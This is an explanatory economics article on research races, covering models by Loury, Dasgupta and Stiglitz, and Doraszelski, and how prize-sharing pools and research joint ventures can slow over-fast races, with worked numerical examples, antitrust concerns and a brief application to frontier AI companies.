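# Prize-sharing and research joint ventures as remedies for research races

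## Research races and the two remedies

A research race, or patent race, is a contest in which several firms pursue the same discovery and the first to make it gets most or all of the reward. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, were among the first economists to model such races. Dasgupta and Stiglitz concluded that competition can push research beyond the level that is best for society. If so, the firms, and perhaps everyone else, could gain from an agreement that makes the race less intense. Economists have studied two such remedies. The firms can agree before the race that the winner will share the prize with the losers, or they can do the research together in a research joint venture. Both are agreements between competitors that affect how hard they compete, and antitrust law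 exists to police such agreements.

### Two firms after one patent

Suppose two drug companies are trying to develop the same new medicine, and only one can patent it. The company that finishes second gets nothing, even if it finishes only a week later and has spent just as much. The *prize* is the profit the winner can expect from being first.

A company that spends more on researching a medicine will probably develop it sooner, and earlier profit is worth more than the same profit later. The company also becomes more likely to finish first, which lowers its rivals' chances. *Distributional Competition* (2026), a theoretical paper on contests, contrasts the value a firm places on winning the whole prize with the value a planner acting for society places only on how much sooner the discovery comes than the other firms would have made it.

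Nobody knows in advance when a research programme will succeed, so the models measure a firm's effort by its *success rate*, which the literature calls a hazard rate. This is the chance per unit of time that the firm makes the discovery, given that nobody has made it yet. In the early models, the rate depends only on what the firm is doing now, not on its past work. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, objected that such a contest is not really a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead. But the assumption keeps the arithmetic short, and the basic problem appears even in these simple models.

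Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, gives an example with two identical firms. With the figures scaled up to millions of dollars, the prize is about $231 million and the interest rate is 5 percent. To double its success rate, a firm must quadruple its yearly research spending. When each firm chooses its own rate, both choose 0.167 a year, roughly a one-in-six chance, and the discovery takes three years on average.

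The *joint optimum* is the effort that maximises the racing firms' combined profit. In this example it is a success rate of only 0.085 for each firm. The discovery then takes almost six years on average, but each firm spends less than $4 million a year on research instead of about $14 million.

Call the joint optimum "slow" and the racing speed "fast". Doraszelski's payoff formula then gives each firm's expected profit, in millions of dollars, for every combination of the two:

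| | Firm B slow | Firm B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A slow** | A gets 73, B gets 73 | A gets 53, B gets 81 |
| **Firm A fast** | A gets 81, B gets 53 | A gets 64, B gets 64 |

Firm A does better by going fast whatever Firm B does. If B is slow, A gets 81 instead of 73, and if B is fast, A gets 64 instead of 53. B is in the same position, so both go fast and get 64 each, although each would get 73 if both went slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

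When A alone speeds up, its chance of winning rises from one half to about two thirds, and the expected wait for the discovery falls from almost six years to four. The trouble is that A gains only $8 million from the extra spending, while B loses $20 million.

### What the public has at stake

The joint optimum is best for the firms, but whether it is best for anyone else depends on the discovery's *social value*, meaning its value to everyone, including the patients who take the medicine and the rival companies that learn from or imitate it.

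Social value can be much larger than the prize. Doraszelski cites case studies of 17 industrial innovations, in which Mansfield and colleagues estimated median rates of return of 56 percent for society and 25 percent for the innovating firm. *R&D Cooperation and Competition* (Katz and Ordover, 1990) cites Bernstein and Nadiri's estimates that in 1981 the social return on research was about twice the private return in the chemical industry and about ten times the private return in scientific instruments. Bernstein and Nadiri attribute that gap to *spillovers*, the part of one firm's research results that its rivals get without paying.

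With a gap of this sort, the race may not be too fast. By Doraszelski's formula, if the medicine were worth about $720 million to society, a little over three times the prize, the racing speed would be exactly right. An agreement that cut both firms' research to their joint optimum would then nearly double the wait for the medicine, while making each firm about $9 million better off.

None of this settles where a real race stands. The estimates above are rates of return, not values, so they can't be plugged directly into the formula. Doraszelski also points to evidence in the other direction: firms surround their inventions with "fences" of further patents that keep others from improving on them, and some of that research may be worth less to society than to the firm that pays for it.

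Belleflamme (2014), in *Patent races*, explains that the value of a second firm in the race depends largely on whether the rivals have different ideas. Trying different approaches to the same problem makes it more likely that somebody will solve it, but firms that try the same approach mostly duplicate each other's work. Belleflamme adds that empirical studies are scarce, partly because firms file patents for many reasons other than beating a rival, which makes races hard to identify.

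Some industries have the opposite problem, too little research. In Doraszelski's second example, both firms get the full reward as soon as either succeeds, because the loser can copy the winner immediately and at no cost. Each firm then prefers to let the other do the work. Both choose a success rate of 0.073, below their joint optimum of 0.129, so an agreement to slow down would hurt even the firms that signed it.

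### Agreements before and after the race

Firms make an *ex ante* agreement before anyone knows who will win and an *ex post* agreement afterwards. The standard ex post agreement is a licence, by which the winner sells others the right to use the discovery.

Firms need to sign a prize-sharing agreement before the race, while none of them knows who will win. Each could still lose, so each has something to gain from a promise that the loser will be paid. Once the race is over, the research money has been spent and the winner has no reason to give part of the prize away.

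Ex post agreements still influence the race somewhat, because a firm that expects to buy a licence if it loses has less to fear from losing. Katz and Ordover therefore warn against comparing a joint venture with a world in which firms share nothing. Some of the sharing might have happened anyway through licences, and the comparison would credit it to the venture.

Firms can also make agreements while the race is still on. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, study a two-stage race and distinguish two such agreements. Under licensing, the leading firm shares its results with the trailing firm. In a research joint venture, the firms coordinate their early research and share what they find.

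### Sharing the prize, sharing the research, or just slowing down

*Prize-sharing* is an agreement, made before the race, that the winner will give part of the prize to the losers. Each firm still runs and pays for its own laboratory and decides how hard to work. The agreement changes only how much more the winner receives than the losers.

In Doraszelski's first example, a payment of about $73 million from the winner to the loser is exactly enough to end the race. The winner keeps $158 million. A firm that speeds up against a slow rival now sees its expected profit fall from 73 to 62, because it pays for the extra research as before but has less to gain from winning. So both firms slow down to the joint optimum without anyone telling them to. Losing has also become worth exactly as much as still being in the race, and neither firm is any worse off if the other hurries. (Doraszelski has a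 public authority set these rewards through the patent system, but the incentives are the same if the firms write the payments into a contract.)

A *research joint venture* involves more of the firms' business than prize-sharing does. Competitors do research together, or they set their budgets together and share the results. Katz and Ordover describe several forms, in which the partners may set up a jointly owned company, join a consortium that does basic research for a whole industry, or invest in an independent startup. They also count looser arrangements as ex ante cooperation, such as a contract in which firms agree in advance to share their results but not their costs.

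A joint venture can change who does the research, how much of it they do and who may use the results. This creates savings that prize-sharing does not offer, because one laboratory can do work that two would otherwise duplicate, and every partner can use what it finds. The partners also pay before any results can leak, so a firm no longer limits its research for fear that rivals will benefit for free.

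A joint venture can slow research down or speed it up. Katz and Ordover show that when firms choose their research budgets together, the effect depends on how one firm's research changes the others' profits. The partners will choose to do less research than they would have done separately if it harms the others, as it usually does when the firms sell competing products under strong patents. They will tend to do more if large spillovers and weak patents mean that one firm's research helps the others.

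A bare agreement to slow down differs from both remedies because the winner still keeps the whole prize and nobody shares any results. The firms are in the top left cell of the table with their incentives unchanged, and a firm that secretly speeds up still goes from 73 to 81. To enforce the agreement, the firms need a way to check on each other and a penalty for cheating. Under prize-sharing, they need to make sure that the winner pays, but nobody has to monitor how fast anyone is working.

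The public also benefits less from an agreement that only slows research. Customers wait longer for the discovery, and the firms don't pool knowledge that could make up for the delay. Such an agreement can be justified only by the money the firms save or by harm that the speed itself was causing.

Firms could also use a joint venture to disguise an agreement to slow research. Katz and Ordover suggest watching for efforts to recruit as many members as possible, which partners would want if they aimed to hold back technical progress. This is plausible because any competitor left outside could continue its research and win.

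### Why antitrust law is involved

The main difficulty is that an agreement to stop wasteful racing can also stop research the public wants. The two cases can be hard to tell apart from outside because in both, the firms spend less and the discovery comes later.

Economic theory offers only limited help in telling them apart. Katz and Ordover reason that firms cooperating across a whole industry will typically do less research than would be ideal, because they ignore their customers' gains. The result may still be better than the race it replaced. Katz and Ordover note that when cooperation leads firms to cut research, one can easily build models in which the cut benefits society and others in which it harms society, and they do not think theory alone can decide between them. Regulators and courts must therefore examine each agreement, which in the United States they do chiefly under the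 Sherman Act, the main federal statute against agreements that restrain trade.

Economists now apply these models to the companies developing the most advanced AI because each company may think that a rival will press ahead if it slows down, even though the heads of several of them supported slower development in September 2026 (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds a danger that the ordinary patent race does not have: a catastrophe at any one company would destroy what all of them stand to win, so a company that speeds up threatens its rivals' future as well as their chance of the prize.

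Days later, on September 18, 2026, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). The subscribers object to the companies agreeing to slow down together, but not to any of them slowing down on its own.

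## Why competing firms can spend too much on research

Whether the public loses from an agreement to slow a research race depends on how fast the firms would have gone without it. In Loury's model, firms go too fast and too many of them take part. But this conclusion is based only on the firms' gains and losses, and it can change when customers' gains and losses are included.

### How Loury's race works

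Loury models a race between identical firms. Each firm decides once, at the start, how much to invest, and that investment sets its success rate for the whole race. For example, a firm might build a laboratory, with a bigger laboratory giving it a higher success rate. Very small laboratories may be inefficient, so at first each extra dollar can raise the success rate by more than the one before. Beyond a certain size, each extra dollar raises it by less.

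The time to discovery follows an exponential distribution, so the success rate stays the same however long the firm has been trying. At a rate of 0.4 a year, a firm has about a one-in-three chance of succeeding within a year, and the average wait is two and a half years. If the firm has found nothing after five years, its expected wait from then on is still two and a half years.

This makes it easy to add firms together. If they work independently, the chance per unit of time that *somebody* makes the discovery is the sum of their success rates. Call that sum H, and call one firm's own rate h. The firm's chance of winning is its share of the total, h/H. With an interest rate of r, a dollar that arrives on the day of discovery is worth H/(r + H) dollars today, on average. Multiply these two fractions by the prize V, subtract the investment, and the firm's expected profit is

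V × h/(r + H) − investment

(Loury pays the winner a steady income for ever instead of a lump sum, so the V in the original paper is a yearly amount and the prize is worth V/r.)

Each firm chooses the investment that maximizes its expected profit, given what it expects the others to do. Because H appears in every firm's formula, a firm that speeds up its research lowers its rivals' expected winnings but ignores their loss when deciding how much to invest. So for any given number of competing firms, each one invests more than it would at the joint optimum.

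Scientists race for discoveries too. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) quote the biologist Peter Medawar, who thought that if Watson and Crick had not found the structure of DNA, somebody else would have, almost certainly Linus Pauling and almost certainly very soon. Being first mattered enormously to Watson and Crick, but if Medawar was right, without them everyone else would only have had to wait a little longer for the discovery.

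Loury also finds that too many firms enter. A newcomer joins the race if it expects to cover its costs, but part of what it expects to win would otherwise have gone to firms already racing, and it ignores their loss. If research has diminishing returns from the first dollar, one more firm can always expect a profit, so in theory entry never stops. If very small laboratories are inefficient, entry stops once expected profits reach zero. By then there are more firms than would be best, and each has a laboratory below the most efficient size.

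In the model, once at least two firms are competing, each extra rival makes the others invest less, because their money is less likely to pay off. The discovery still comes sooner, as long as firms cut back only a little when a rival speeds up its research.

### The race in numbers

In this made-up example, the prize is $100 million and the interest rate is 10 percent. A firm pays $40 million up front for each unit of yearly success rate, so a rate of 0.1 costs $4 million. Its expected profit, in millions of dollars, is 100h/(0.1 + H) − 40h, where h is the firm's success rate and H is the combined rate of all firms.

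At the joint optimum, a little more speed adds exactly as much to the firms' combined winnings as it costs. That happens when 10/(0.1 + H)² equals 40, which gives H = 0.4. The racing firms stop only when a little more speed no longer pays *for the firm that buys it*, and that happens much later:

| | Total success rate per year | Average wait | Prize after discounting ($m) | Total investment ($m) | Total expected profit ($m) |
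|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum | 0.40 | 2.5 years | 80.0 | 16.0 | 64.0 |
| Two firms racing | 1.24 | 10 months | 92.6 | 49.7 | 42.8 |
| Three firms racing | 1.62 | 7 months | 94.2 | 64.6 | 29.6 |
| Unlimited entry | 2.40 | 5 months | 96.0 | 96.0 | 0 |

When two firms race, the prize comes sooner and is worth $12.6 million more, but the firms spend an extra $33.7 million to get it. With unlimited entry, firms spend the entire value of the prize trying to win it, which economists call *rent dissipation*.

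At the joint optimum, the two firms each have a rate of 0.2. If one of them buys an extra 0.01 for $400,000, its expected winnings rise by about $1.2 million, so this looks like an excellent investment to that firm. But only about $400,000 of the gain comes from making the discovery sooner. The other $800,000 or so comes out of the rival's expected winnings, so the two firms together spend $400,000 to gain roughly $400,000.

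Entry works the same way. A fourth firm would join the three in the table because it could expect a profit of $5.6 million, but the other three would lose almost $13 million between them.

The example also shows why Loury's prediction about investment per firm applies only when there are at least two firms. A firm with no rivals would invest $16 million. With one rival it invests almost $25 million, because it now has a reason to hurry. With two rivals it invests about $21.5 million, because the second rival mostly lowers its chance of getting the money back.

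Firms hurry both because delay makes the prize worth less and because a rival might win it first. Changing the interest rate separates these two motives. If the rate falls from 10 to 5 percent, delay matters less and the joint optimum drops from 0.40 to 0.30, but the two-firm race speeds up slightly, from 1.24 to 1.25. The race barely responds because each firm is hurrying mainly to beat the other.

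### When firms pay as they go

In Loury's model, a firm commits all its money before the race starts. This assumption fits a laboratory building better than salaries and materials, which a firm can stop paying for when the race is over. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, replaced most of the up-front investment with a running cost that ends as soon as any firm makes the discovery.

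With this change, an extra rival makes each firm spend *more*. An up-front investment costs the same however long the race lasts, so a new rival lowers its expected return without lowering its cost. With running costs, a new rival also shortens the time a firm has to pay them. And staying in a crowded race is worth less, so a firm has more to gain from winning right away.

Doraszelski's example of the two drug companies uses running costs, so it can show the size of the effect. If the formula is extended to a third company, each company's research spending rises from about $14 million a year to about $18 million, and the average wait for the medicine falls from three years to about 21 months.

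Loury's finding that laboratories end up too small also no longer holds after the change. But the two findings about waste still hold. Each firm spends more than it would at the joint optimum, and too many firms enter. The argument that firms overspend therefore doesn't depend on how they pay for research. It also can't be tested just by watching how firms respond to a new rival, since they may be spending too much whether they raise or cut their spending in response.

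Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, lets firms adjust their effort during the race, up to a date at which they all give up. Like Lee and Wilde, Reinganum finds that each firm works harder when it has more rivals, provided patents are perfect. Firms also work harder as the final date approaches.

### When one firm already owns the market

Often one of the competitors already sells the product that the discovery would improve or replace, so unlike the firms considered so far, it has existing sales to lose.

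Dasgupta and Stiglitz treat competition in research separately from competition in selling the existing product. In their model, competition in research raises the level of innovation, possibly too far, while competition among sellers of the existing product lowers it compared with a monopoly. In 1962, Kenneth Arrow had reached a different conclusion about competition among sellers. Gilbert's survey *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006) explains his reasoning. A monopolist that nobody can challenge already earns a good profit from the old technology, and an invention would partly replace that profit. A firm in a competitive industry has little profit to replace, so it gains more from the same invention. Economists call this the *replacement effect*.

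Arrow's monopolist can take its time because no one else is trying to make the discovery. Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that, under certain conditions, a monopolist with a challenger profits from pre-empting its rivals, meaning that it makes the discovery before they can and so stays a monopolist.

Gilbert explains the incentive with a 1982 model by Gilbert and Newbery, in which the firm that spends the most is certain to get the patent. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million from its market, but if a newcomer got the patent, the two would compete and earn $35 million each. The newcomer would spend up to $35 million to get the patent. The monopolist would spend up to $65 million, the profit it would lose if the newcomer entered. It can outspend the newcomer even though, in these made-up figures, the invention adds nothing to its profit. Its customers then pay higher prices because the patent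 keeps the competitor out.

This result depends heavily on certainty about what research spending will achieve. Gilbert describes Reinganum's 1983 reply, a model in which spending more only improves a firm's odds of success. If the invention would make the old technology obsolete, the monopolist invests less than its challenger because of Arrow's replacement effect. If customers would still see the old product as a close substitute, the monopolist may again invest more than its challenger, and Gilbert finds plausible examples in which it invests more than twice as much.

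If research involves no luck, there may not be much of a race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that in Dasgupta and Stiglitz's model without uncertainty, a tiny advantage lets the leading firm act like a monopolist and still keep its rival out. Loury's model has no such leader, so races in which firms can pull ahead need different models.

### What the firms choose to work on

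Even if the firms together spend the right amount, they may spend it on the wrong projects. Dasgupta and Stiglitz concluded that firms in a market may do research too fast and take too little risk. Dasgupta and Maskin also found that research goes too fast, but that in many cases firms take too much risk.

In their example, two firms compete and the one with the better result wins. Firm B has a project whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 5. Firm A can choose a similar project or a riskier one with a result between 3 and 6. Both average 4.5. If A chooses the safer project, B is sure to win with a 5 and sure to lose with a 4. If A chooses the riskier one, B might lose with a 5 or win with a 4. This hurts B on balance, because winning with a 5 pays more than winning with a 4. A ignores this harm, so it takes more risk than is best for the two firms together.

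The argument holds only if very good results are reasonably likely, a condition that Dasgupta and Maskin state. So neither paper's conclusion about risk holds for every race.

Dasgupta and Maskin are more interested in whether competitors choose projects that are too similar. They object that Loury, among others, assumed that one firm's chance of success is independent of another's. Researchers often read the same publications and have the same ideas about how to solve a problem. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor which estimated that by the end of 1947, perhaps 25 organisations could have made one just from knowing it was possible.

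An example shows why firms might choose the same research method. Two firms are competing for a $100 million prize, and the standard method has a 50 percent chance of working. If both use it, they succeed or fail together, and each is equally likely to be first, so each can expect $25 million. There is also an unusual method, which has only a 30 percent chance of working but doesn't depend on whether the standard one works. If one firm switched to it, the chance that at least one firm succeeds would rise from 50 to 65 percent. But neither firm switches, because the one that did could expect only $22.5 million, while its rival could expect $42.5 million.

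In this case, trying a different method would help the firm's rival, which might then be the only one to succeed. The firm gains nothing from this help, so it stays with the standard method.

In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, such crowding can also lead firms to spend too little, because unusual projects cost more than the familiar ones firms crowd onto. Dasgupta and Maskin leave open whether competition leads to too much research investment overall.

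Competing firms don't always choose badly. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation*, study two firms that can switch at any time between a traditional method and a new one that may or may not be good. The firms make the same choices as a cartel would if they are equally able to exploit a good new method, so the race causes no loss in that case, but their choices differ from the cartel's if one firm is better at exploiting it.

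Competitors can crowd onto the same problem as well as the same method. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) hold the total number of researchers fixed, so there can't be too much research overall, and ask which problems the researchers choose. Suppose there are two researchers and two problems, one worth $100 million and the other $60 million. A researcher working alone has a 50 percent chance of solving either problem, and two working on the same problem have a 75 percent chance. If both choose the bigger problem, each can expect $37.5 million. Switching to the smaller one would bring only $30 million, so both stay. Together they produce $75 million in expected value, but they would produce $80 million if they split up.

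The loss is small here, but Hopenhayn and Squintani argue that it can become very large as researchers move from problem to problem. In their full model, the most valuable problems attract so many researchers that the total value of research is no higher than if everyone had worked on the least valuable problem that anyone solves. Patents don't help, because they give researchers rights to solutions but not to unsolved problems. An agreement to do less research wouldn't help either if the firms still crowded onto the same problems.

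### When the race is not fast enough

Loury sets aside any difference between the prize and the discovery's social value in his two findings about waste. Dasgupta and Maskin do the same in most of their analysis by assuming that the winner receives everything the discovery is worth to society. This is a sensible way to isolate the effects of racing, but it leaves out the main reason to think firms do too little research.

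Later inventors can get part of a discovery's value, just as customers and imitators do. Hopenhayn and Squintani review work on inventions that build on one another, where one inventor's discovery makes it possible for others to invent more. Unless the first inventor can collect something from the later ones, its prize leaves out much of what it contributed. Hopenhayn and Squintani also mention an older worry that firms may be unable to raise enough money for research.

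In the made-up race, the best speed for society is the one at which a little more speed adds as much social value as it costs. If the discovery is worth $100 million to society, the same as the prize, the best total success rate is 0.40. At $500 million it is about 1.02, and at $722 million it is 1.24, the same as in the two-firm race. The race is therefore excessive only if the social value is below about 7.2 times the prize.

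That multiple was a little over three in Doraszelski's example, and in this one it would be about 13.5 if the interest rate were 5 percent. It rises with the number of competitors. With three firms, the race would be too fast until the social value reached almost 12 times the prize, and with unlimited entry, until it reached 25 times.

A race can be too fast, however, and still be better for the public than an agreement to slow down. If the discovery is worth $500 million, society gains $414.6 million after paying for research done at the best possible speed. The two-firm race goes somewhat faster and yields $413.0 million, so the excess speed costs society only about $1.5 million. If the firms agreed to slow down to the speed that is best for them jointly, research would go too slowly and society would gain only $384 million, more than $30 million below the best possible result.

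In this example, the public is better off with the race than with the firms' joint optimum once the social value passes about 2.7 times the prize. Between 2.7 and 7.2 times, the firms race too fast, but an agreement on the speed that suits them best would leave the public worse off. The models of overspending can't justify such an agreement without an estimate of how much of the discovery's value the winner will keep.

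Loury's conclusion also depends on the loser getting nothing. Reinganum allows an imitator to copy the discovery at no cost and earn a reward from it. The larger that reward, the less effort firms make before the final date. Adding rivals may then lower each firm's effort instead of raising it, since there is a good chance that one of them will make a discovery the firm can copy.

Doraszelski turns this into a test for a race between two identical firms. The firms do more research than is best for them jointly if losing is worse than still being in the race, and less if losing is better. In the example with perfect patents, the loser gets nothing, while staying in the race is worth $64 million. In the example with free imitation, the loser immediately earns about $230 million, while staying in the race is worth $158 million.

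## Agreements to share the prize

Prize-sharing works only if the losers get the right amount. If the payment is too small, the firms still race, and if it is too large, each leaves the work to the others. The made-up race for a $100 million prize shows how large the payment should be.

### How much of the prize to share

Suppose the firms agree that the winner will put part of the prize into a pool, which all of them, including the winner, then divide equally. The *pooled fraction*, s, is the part that goes into the pool. With n firms and a prize of V, the winner ends up with W and each loser with L:

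W = V(1 − s + s/n)

L = sV/n

If two firms pool 80 percent of the $100 million prize, the winner keeps $20 million and each firm takes $40 million from the pool. The winner ends up with $60 million and the loser with $40 million, so winning is worth only $20 million more than losing. In general, if the firms pool a share s of a prize V, the gap between the winner's payoff W and the loser's payoff L is W − L = (1 − s)V.

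As before, h is a firm's own success rate, H is the combined rate of all the firms and r is the interest rate. Speed costs k for each unit of success rate, which is $40 million in this example. A firm now earns something whether it wins or loses, so its expected profit is

[hW + (H − h)L]/(r + H) − kh

The firm buys more speed until a little more no longer pays. That happens when

rW + (H − h)(W − L) = k(r + H)²

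The left side contains the firm's two reasons to hurry. The first term is what it gains by winning sooner, and the second is what it gains by winning instead of a rival. A larger pool shrinks the second term by narrowing the gap between W and L.

The firms' joint optimum, H*, depends only on how soon somebody wins, so it satisfies rV = k(r + H*)². To make each firm stop at that speed, the pool has to make the left side of the firm's condition equal to rV. When the firms are identical, a firm's rivals account for (n − 1)/n of the total success rate. Putting in the formulas for W and L, and cancelling (n − 1)/n from both sides, leaves

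rs = H*(1 − s), or s = H*/(r + H*)

In the example, H* is 0.4 and r is 0.1, so the firms should pool 80 percent of the prize. The formula no longer contains n, so this share is the same for two firms as for twenty.

The fraction H*/(r + H*) is also the value, at the start of the race, of a dollar paid on the day of discovery, which here is 80 cents. Each firm's place in the unfinished race is therefore worth $40 million, not counting money already spent. The pool pays the loser the same amount, so a firm has no reason to fear losing.

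The $73 million payment in Doraszelski's example follows the same rule but amounts to a pooled fraction of only 63 percent. The two drug companies in that example pay for their research as they go, so a company still in the race has more research costs ahead. Those costs make its place in the race worth less, so a smaller payment compensates it for losing that place.

This is how the two-firm race changes as the firms pool more of the prize:

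| Pooled fraction | Winner gets ($m) | Loser gets ($m) | Total success rate per year | Average wait | Total expected profit ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 1.24 | 10 months | 42.8 |
| 40% | 80 | 20 | 0.79 | 15 months | 57.2 |
| 80% | 60 | 40 | 0.40 | 2.5 years | 64.0 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 0.25 | almost 4 years | 61.6 |

Two firms that pool half as much of the prize as they should still get about two thirds of the possible gain. They therefore lose fairly little if they can't agree on the exact amount, as long as they agree to share a good part of the prize.

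The right fraction to pool depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were $1 billion and research still cost the same, the firms should pool about 94 percent of it. A bigger prize justifies a faster joint pace, and when the discovery is close, a place in the race is worth almost as much as a share of the prize.

Paying the losers is not the only way to slow the race. Doraszelski shows that many combinations of rewards produce the same speed. In that example, a public authority could give the loser nothing and cut the winner's reward from $231 million to $112 million. Both companies would slow down exactly as much as they do with the $73 million payment, but each could expect a profit of only $27 million instead of $73 million. Firms that write their own contract will naturally prefer to keep the money among themselves. (The Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies promise away part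 of any extraordinary profits, would instead send money outside the group.)

### Too much sharing

If the two firms pool the whole prize, they work too slowly. The total success rate drops to 0.254, well below the joint optimum of 0.40, because each firm pays the full cost of any extra speed but receives only half of the gain. Each firm would like the other to do more of the work, which economists call *free-riding*.

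Under full pooling, the firms' incentives also determine only their total effort, not how they divide it. One firm might do all the research and expect $25.7 million while the other did nothing and expected $35.9 million. Pooling 80 percent prevents this, because a firm that did nothing while its partner worked at the agreed pace would expect $26.7 million, less than the $32 million it could earn by doing its part.

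Full pooling is a small mistake for two firms, costing them $2.4 million together, but a serious one for a larger group. With ten firms, each receives a tenth of what its own work brings in, and total expected profit falls to $34.4 million, which is still more than the $9.1 million they would make by racing. With 25 firms, none finds it worthwhile to start research.

Jansen (1999), in *Strategic Information Revelation and Revenue Sharing in an R&D Race*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Two firms first do research to find out whether a project is easy or difficult, and then decide how hard to work on developing it. When the results of the early research are public and the winner takes all, the firms spend too much on development, for the usual reason, and too little on the early research, because each can learn from the other's results.

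Jansen then gives the loser a share of the revenue. For a given belief about how hard the project is, development effort falls in proportion to that share, so a 20 percent share cuts it by 20 percent. But a small share encourages early research, because a firm that discovers the project is easy makes its rival work harder too, and it now receives part of whatever the rival earns. Total profit therefore rises at first as the loser's share increases. Beyond some share smaller than half, more sharing reduces early research as well, because neither firm expects to earn much from the development that follows. With an equal split, which is the same as full pooling, the firms do too little development.

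The best degree of sharing is much lower in this model than in the numerical race. Jansen's formulas imply that the loser should get at most a quarter of the revenue if the aim is to bring development to the level best for the two firms. This means pooling at most 50 percent of the revenue. The 80 percent figure therefore depends on one set of assumptions and is not a rule of thumb. In both models, some sharing raises joint profit, but complete sharing is too much.

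Jansen compares the arrangement to revenue-sharing in American sports leagues, citing a 1995 book by Robert Frank and Philip Cook. Winning teams attract bigger audiences, so owners who keep all their ticket and television income have a strong reason to outbid each other for star players. When the owners share that income, they bid less.

Sharing may also affect how secretive firms are. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that very strong rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing useful discoveries they make along the way, which slows everyone down. A smaller gap between winning and losing should reduce this secrecy but may not eliminate it. In Jansen's model, firms that share an intermediate part of their revenue never reveal everything they have learned about the project's difficulty, even if they could prove it.

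### The firms' best pool and the public's

The 80 percent pool maximises the firms' profit. Less sharing would be better for society if the discovery is worth more to society than to the winner.

Suppose the discovery is worth $300 million to society, three times the prize. The best total success rate is then 0.77 instead of 0.40, and two firms reach it by pooling about 42 percent:

| | Total expected profit of the two firms ($m) | Net gain to society, including the firms ($m) |
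|---|---|---|
| No pool | 42.8 | 227.9 |
| 42% pooled | 57.8 | 234.7 |
| 80% pooled | 64.0 | 224.0 |
| 100% pooled | 61.6 | 205.0 |

Pooling 42 percent of the prize is better than the race for the firms and for society as a whole, although customers wait somewhat longer. The firms would rather pool 80 percent, which earns them a combined $6 million more. That would leave society worse off than the race would, so somebody other than the firms would have to set the limit.

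Setting the right limit would be hard, because it depends on the ratio of the discovery's social value to the prize, which nobody knows precisely. If the social value is twice the prize, the best pooled fraction for two firms is about 58 percent. At five times the prize it is about 20 percent, and beyond 7.2 times any sharing slows the discovery too much. The best fraction also rises with the number of firms, since a more crowded race needs more slowing down. With three firms and a social value of three times the prize, it is 54 percent.

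Governments can also make firms share the prize without any agreement, by weakening the winner's patent. De Meza, La Manna and McLeod (1989), in *The case for permissive patents*, argue that the law should allow several prizes instead of one, and that even abolishing patents might be an improvement because it would raise the rewards for finishing late. Denicolò and Franzoni (2010), in *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races*, disagree. Letting later inventors into the market if they made the discovery independently may turn the race into a waiting game and encourage firms to spend money on duplicating the invention. Accounting for these effects, they find that winner-takes-all is better in a broad range of cases, especially in highly innovative industries.

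A contract between the firms to pool the prize avoids part of this objection. It pays the losers as soon as one firm wins, so they can stop work that day, whereas the patent rule requires a firm to finish its own version of the discovery before it gets anything. But any large payment for losing can still cause a waiting game.

### What the firms need to observe

A pool, unlike an agreement only to slow down, doesn't require anyone to monitor the firms' effort. If the two firms had no pool but agreed on budgets that gave each a success rate of 0.2, each would expect a profit of $32 million. A firm that secretly raised its rate to 0.57 would expect $42.7 million, while its rival's expected profit would fall to $15.1 million. Each firm would therefore want to inspect the other's laboratory. Gan notes the same weakness in a common speed limit for AI companies, since a company that cheated could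 still improve its chances by advancing in secret.

With 80 percent of the prize pooled, the same secret increase would lower the cheater's expected profit from $32 million to $25.8 million. The rival's expected profit would stay at $32 million, because getting its $40 million sooner would exactly offset its lower chance of winning, so it would have no reason to send inspectors.

The firms must be able to observe the size of the prize. A winner that sells many products could charge unrelated costs to the new one, or delay some of its income until the agreement expires. If both firms expect the winner to hide 40 percent of the profit, their 80 percent pool works like a 48 percent pool, and the total success rate rises from 0.40 to 0.71. The firms can still expect $59.4 million between them, compared with $42.8 million from open racing.

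The firms could avoid the accounting by agreeing that the winner will pay the loser a fixed $40 million, since they would then only need to know who won. But they would have to choose the amount before the race, when they could only guess what the prize would be worth. If the discovery turned out to be worth $30 million, the winner would owe more than it had won. Under either kind of agreement, the loser depends on a court to enforce the contract, and a court will not enforce a profit pool that antitrust law forbids.

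### When the discovery may be impossible

Somebody always succeeds eventually in the numerical race, but *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (Wu, 2023) studies researchers who don't know whether there is anything to find. At every moment they divide their effort between the research and ordinary business that brings in a steady income. The longer they go without success, the more they doubt that the discovery is possible. At some point it is best for all of them to give up, so sharing has to get them to quit at the right time.

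If a discovery leaves the losers worse off than they were with their ordinary business, researchers continue too long. Each has lost faith in the project but keeps working for fear that somebody else will succeed. If they split everything equally, they give up too early, because each would like the others to keep searching. Wu proves that they quit at the right time only if a loser is exactly as well off after the discovery as it was with its ordinary business. This condition does not depend on how much the winner receives or on the number of researchers.

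Wu applies the result to drug companies, proposing that the losers receive "participation trophies" to make up for the profit they lose when a better medicine arrives. For example, suppose a rival's success would cut a company's profit from its current medicine from $10 million a year to $6 million. At an interest rate of 10 percent, that loss is worth $40 million today, so the winner should pay the company that amount. A regulator could enforce the payment without knowing when the research began or what anybody spent on it. The same payment also works if the companies can't see one another's research.

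Sometimes the losers should pay the winner instead. Wu imagines people fishing in a lake that may have no fish. The first catch helps everyone by showing that there are fish, so each person is tempted to let the others search. The group can reward the winner with a betting pool that goes to whoever catches the first fish and is refunded if no one catches anything.

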